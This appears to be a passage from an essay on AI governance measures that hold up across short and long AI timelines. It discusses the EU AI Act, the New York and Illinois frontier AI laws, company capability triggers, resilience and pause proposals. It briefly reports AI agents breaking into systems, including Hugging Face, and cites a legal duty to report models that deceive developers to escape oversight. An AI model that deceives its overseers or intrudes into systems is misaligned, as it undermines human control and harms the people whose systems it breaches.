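| Tracking AI progress and paying a small research group | A few million to tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Training officials and building a research field | Salaries and some people's best years, though general skills keep their value |
| Large research programmes on current AI systems | Most results that apply only to designs developers later abandon |
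| Binding rules for a few dangerous uses | The cost of complying, and the benefits of those uses until lawmakers change the rules |
| A long general halt to AI development | Years of benefits across the economy, and whatever people would have learned from using AI |

Announcing a definite year does almost no harm at first, but if the year proves wrong, the loss of trust can last for decades. Giving up a degree or retirement savings may harm the person greatly, though it affects society little.

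A measure's design can change its place in the table. A halt that begins only when AI can automate programming, as in Gan's model, imposes no burden while AI is far from that point. A restriction that expires after two years unless lawmakers renew it limits the harm if it was a mistake, although companies may wait for it to end.

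## Safety and governance measures that work on short and long timelines

Some preparations for transformative AI are worth making whether it arrives in three years or in thirty. A measure is robust to timelines if it helps soon, still helps decades from now, can be undone without much waste, and doesn't require anyone to guess the date. Few measures meet all four conditions. A law that makes AI companies report serious accidents comes close, because the reports are useful from the start and lawmakers could repeal it without wasting much. A new research institute that needs eight years to get going would not help soon, and a rule written for one design of AI may not help decades from now.

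In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the think tank RAND divide policies in a similar way. They think governments need technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and forums for international talks on any timeline. They think strict safety requirements in the next few years make sense only if artificial general intelligence is near, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it isn't. Language models wrote most of the paper's first draft under the researchers' direction.

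### Robust decision making

Policy analysts have a method for choosing under deep uncertainty, which is when people can't agree on a model or on the probabilities to put into it. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed it and called it robust decision making. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes it as a way to use computers for better decisions rather than better predictions. It works roughly like this:

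1. List some policies and a large number of plausible futures, without deciding how likely each future is.
2. Work out how each policy would do in each future.
3. Look for what the futures in which a policy fails have in common.
4. Change the policy to deal with those failures, and test it again.

Suppose a country can train a full staff of AI inspectors now for $1 billion. The training takes five years, and the country has to repeat it every decade. Or it can keep a small team for $0.2 billion a decade and expand it after a warning, which takes two years and costs another $0.8 billion. Being unprepared when AI arrives would cost $10 billion. The table gives the total cost in billions of dollars.

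| Policy | AI in 3 years | AI in 10 years | AI in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train everyone now | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| Small team, four years' warning | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Small team, one year's warning | 11 | 11 | 11.4 |

If the country can accept any total up to $2 billion, training everyone now stays within that limit for only one of the three arrival dates. The small team stays within it for all three dates if the warning is long, and for none if it is short. Officials who favour the small team can therefore study how much warning they would get instead of arguing about when AI will arrive.

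They can't avoid probabilities altogether, though. If AI is thirty years away, the small team costs less on average than repeated training only when the chance of a short warning is below 16%. Somebody also has to choose which futures to test and how much cost is acceptable. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) examine the rule behind the method, "robust satisficing", which roughly means choosing a policy that does well enough across a wide range of futures. The rule can be made precise in several ways, and choosing among them requires further argument.

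Hardly anyone seems to have applied the full method to AI. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a 2026 proposal, suggests building software that generates tens of thousands of possible futures so that think tanks can test their plans against them. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance. The proposal compares ordinary scenario planning to preparing for a game of Othello by working out the opponent's most likely moves. That preparation is useless once the opponent plays something else. A player who instead tests a simple strategy on billions of games learns where it fails, such as in the endgame, and can prepare for those positions.

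### Four groups of measures

The table below is a rough judgement, not the output of a model. It assumes that work on each measure starts or continues now.

| Measures | AI in 3 years | AI in 10 years | AI in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information: incident reports, audits, outside evaluators | Useful if the duties are already in force | Very useful, since regulators will have learned what to ask | Useful if lawmakers keep the definitions up to date |
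| Trigger-based measures | Useful only if the response is ready and binding | Probably at their best | Cheap while they wait, but the triggers may no longer fit |
| Resilience: cyber defence, biosecurity, stronger institutions | Quick fixes help, but institutions change too slowly | Very useful | Very useful, and also against dangers unrelated to AI |
| Capacity: trained staff, technical safety research | Mostly limited to people who are already trained | Very useful | General skills last, but results about today's systems may not |

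Information is the best measure overall because it helps people with every other measure in the table. It also helps settle the dispute over timelines, since reports from inside AI companies are some of the best evidence of how fast AI is improving.

### What the new laws show about lead times

Companies that provide general-purpose AI models have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025. But the European Commission could investigate and fine them only from 2 August 2026, as Soares explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The Commission therefore gained these powers more than five years after the Act was proposed in April 2021. If a country started today and moved at the same pace, Toby Ord's forecast implies about a 20% chance that transformative AI would arrive before the country could enforce its rules. Daniel Kokotajlo's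 forecast implies a chance of more than 50% that AI matching top human experts would arrive before then.

The European Commission can now evaluate AI models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). In July 2026, just before the Commission could impose such fines, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the AI development platform Hugging Face.

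So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. The requests covered security, external evaluations, and how companies monitor models after release. By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recorded, where these had affected the EU, and what they had changed since, as Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The same newsletter describes an open letter urging EU leaders to ensure that the requests are followed by evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The signatories also want the EU to check what companies declare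 about themselves, because the EU's strictest duties depend on it.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The largest developers will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. They will also have to send New York a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments every quarter, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). On a three-year timeline, the law would be in force for most of those three years.

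The final version of New York's RAISE Act is weaker than an earlier text in one respect, since it evidently doesn't require an annual independent audit. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* lists the audit among the duties in the earlier text, but Illinois's law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, was the first in the country to mandate such audits, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. New York's law may also not last, since President Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

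CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that lawmakers kept the audits but moved their effective date from 2027 to 2028. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors had no established national standards to apply. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, thought that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. Starting in 2027, developers must disclose who owns them, and false statements about catastrophic risk become illegal. Incident reporting, like the audits, starts in 2028, according to the table of duties in National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

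Whether that delay matters depends on the forecast. Lifland and colleagues' forecast gives roughly a 50% chance that AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before the audits start. Ord's forecast, which concerns a somewhat different milestone, puts the chance under 10%. If AI is ten or thirty years away, an extra year for auditors to agree on standards could easily be worthwhile.

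### Rules that go out of date

All three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Analysts expect about 30 models to pass that threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, so the laws will soon cover many models that are no longer near the frontier. The laws may also miss some dangerous models, because if algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, in about two years a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model using a tenth as many operations.

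In *A Moving Target*, Leicht says he thinks this problem is deep. The people drafting the EU's AI Act repeatedly wrote rules for the technology of the day and found that it had changed. He doesn't know whether governments should regulate models, systems or companies, because he doesn't know what kind of AI current progress will lead to. This is a good reason to doubt detailed rules if timelines are long, and to some extent if they are short.

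Other parts of the laws should stay useful longer. Illinois will require developers to report a model if, outside a controlled test, it deceives them to escape their oversight in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. That duty makes sense for any kind of AI. Lawmakers can also plan for revision. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends that, by default, regulators update the rules for new technologies as they learn.

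### Triggers at AI companies

A trigger-based measure is a commitment made now that takes effect when someone observes a stated capability or event. It should suit people who distrust forecasts, since it demands little while AI is far off and doesn't require anyone to predict when it will arrive. There are precedents outside AI. *How to legislate for AI in an age of uncertainty*, on the Financial Times' Chinese site (FT中文网), points out that US states have passed laws on abortion, Medicaid and rent control that take effect only if a specified event happens first.

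AI companies have the longest record with triggers for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI sorts models by risk, and its top two levels are "High" and "Critical". It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyber risk as a precaution, according to the model's February 2026 system card. On 1 September it classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the first of its models at that level. It began releasing Astra two days later but restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

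So OpenAI acted when the trigger was met. It had also paused internal work on Astra in August wherever that work didn't meet its strengthened controls. But it responded to the trigger by restricting use of the model rather than withholding it, and OpenAI itself judged whether the restrictions were enough. The seven months between the two levels are also a useful measure of warning time. That is long enough for a bank to replace some vulnerable software, but too short for any government to train a new generation of security specialists.

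Anthropic's policy had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but the company dropped that pledge in February 2026, before it had to act on it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. It is least likely to have that lead in a close race, which is when pausing would set it back most and when people on short timelines would most want a pause. Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, since a company that pauses alone may fall behind a less careful one. But the change shows that a company can revise a voluntary trigger for pausing when it becomes inconvenient.

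*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a partial remedy. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans with a public authority, explaining how they would respond to particular emergencies and what would trigger each response. The authority could then find gaps and conflicts in the plans before an emergency. Companies might also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act.

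The bond would have to be large. If pausing would cost a company $5 billion in lost business and breaking its promise would cost a $1 billion bond, the company would save $4 billion by breaking the promise. Fines can also be too small. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is about $300 million, but New York's is $3 million, even for repeated violations.

Sarma and colleagues doubt that triggers should set off fixed responses. AI has already passed professional exams and many tests that people expected to last for years, and governments didn't change policy much after any of them. Dangerous thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people argue about what it means when AI crosses one. Sarma and colleagues would instead use triggers to force a review, for instance when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own or has automated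 more than half of AI research. This seems right for broad policy, but a review is a weak response to a fast-moving danger. Infobae reports that New York's governor is considering adding an emergency shut-off to the RAISE Act, and a shut-off has to work without waiting for a review.

A trigger also works only if someone sees the event in time. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* points out that companies and governments have reasons to keep their most advanced work secret, so outsiders may not learn of it until they already need to respond. Triggers therefore depend partly on incident reports and outside evaluators.

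### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who object to basing policy on extinction probabilities, expect AI to change society over decades because people and organisations are slow to adopt new tools. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they propose that policy concentrate on resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, instead of trying to prevent every dangerous use of a model. Someone planning a cyberattack still has to get past the victim's defences, and someone designing a virus still has to make it. Better defences at those points work no matter which AI system an attacker uses, if any.

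Resilience is attractive for anyone unsure about AI timelines. Good backups help a hospital in 2029 and in 2056, even if AI never gets much better. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds an economic reason. He expects frequent AI accidents, so the country that gains most may be one that adopts AI later but loses less to accidents. In that case, resilience is economically worthwhile even without a catastrophe.

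In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts responded to a pandemic started by the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. The exercises exposed gaps in the country's ability to respond. Many of the remedies, such as faster detection of new diseases, would help equally against a natural virus.

The main objection is that resilience may fail if change is fast. Suppose defenders need three months to deal with each new kind of attack. If a new kind appears every six months, they are exposed half the time, which is bad but bearable. If one appears every two months, they keep falling further behind. Mengesha similarly notes that nuclear regulators and public health agencies learned to coordinate over decades, partly from disasters, but AI incidents may do more harm and leave institutions less time to respond.

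Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that defenders will have AI too, so their three months may shrink. That is probably true for finding and fixing software flaws, but less so for vaccinating a population or passing a law. Their argument also relies on a forecast that adoption will be slow enough to give society time to adapt. If it is faster, resilience will still reduce the damage, but it may not be enough without limits on the most dangerous models.

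The value of some resilience measures depends on timelines. Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition among AI developers, including through openly released models, because it avoids depending on a few companies. They acknowledge that such measures might make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one is built. Backups and disease surveillance don't have that drawback, so a government unsure about timelines should start with them.

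### Staff and research

People who understand AI take years to train, and governments need them for almost every other measure in the table. The EU's AI Office added 38 people as enforcement began, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York has opened a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI, with $55 million in funding. Neither organisation is large compared with the companies it is supposed to check.

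If AI arrives in three years, most people who start training now will be too late. Sarma and colleagues admit that many of their recommendations would take too long on the shortest timelines, and they advise starting with whatever governments can do quickly. Hiring people who already work on AI is faster than training new ones, and outside evaluators can provide expertise that a government lacks.

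If AI timelines are long, the problem for governments is keeping their expert staff. Tech Policy Press' *Future AI progress might not be linear* warns that a lull in progress could make policymakers complacent while companies press them to remove safeguards. Governments might then dismiss their experts just before progress resumes. It would help to fund these experts for several years at a time and give them work that is useful during a lull, such as checking the AI that hospitals and banks already use.

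Preparing for job losses raises the same problem. Governments can wait for evidence of unemployment before paying for large retraining schemes, but Sarma and colleagues point out that the schemes take years to legislate and set up. It makes sense to build the administrative system early and spend most of the money only if it is needed.

### Whether a pause is robust to timelines

Some campaigners argue that pausing frontier AI development is a good idea on any timeline. One says that people who change their plans with every new forecast have chosen plans that are too fragile. The demand for a pause stays the same whether AGI is two years away or fifteen, so campaigners can call their representatives instead of debating dates. The same campaigner complains that people abandon good projects that would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for faster, worse ones, a complaint Ord would agree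 with.

The value of a pause depends on the forecast, even if the demand for one may not. If transformative AI is three years away, even a short pause could give researchers and governments more time, provided it started soon. The RAISE Act took a year and a half from passage to its effective date, and a pause law on the same schedule would use up half of the three years. If transformative AI is thirty years away, an indefinite pause starting now would give up decades of improvements for protection that could have waited. Pausing only frontier models would limit the loss, since people would still have today's AI, but wouldn't remove it.

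The campaigner's answer is that the risk has been "too high and too close" for at least two years. "Too close" is a claim about timelines, while "too high" could support a pause without any forecast if today's systems are already too dangerous to develop further. This year's break-ins by AI agents are some evidence that they are. But this argument depends on how dangerous current AI is, which people dispute as much as timelines.

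Someone replying to the campaigner lists several decisions that do depend on timing. Whom to lobby, and how, depends on whether the current US administration will still be in office when people make the most important choices about AI. It also matters whether those people will remember what campaigners said years earlier. Timing affects choices about study, spending and research too. The person replying agrees, though, that people plan too much around median dates.

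Uuk's newsletter reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Campaigners for a pause who expect AI in 2028 have to persuade this Congress and this president, while those who expect it in 2036 can spend years building public support first.

A pause that begins only when AI crosses a stated threshold works better on long timelines, because it has little downside until then. On short timelines, its value depends on whether anyone notices the threshold in time and whether developers are bound to stop. Anthropic's change of policy is a reason not to rely on voluntary promises to stop, and a law would need inspectors who could check that the companies had stopped.
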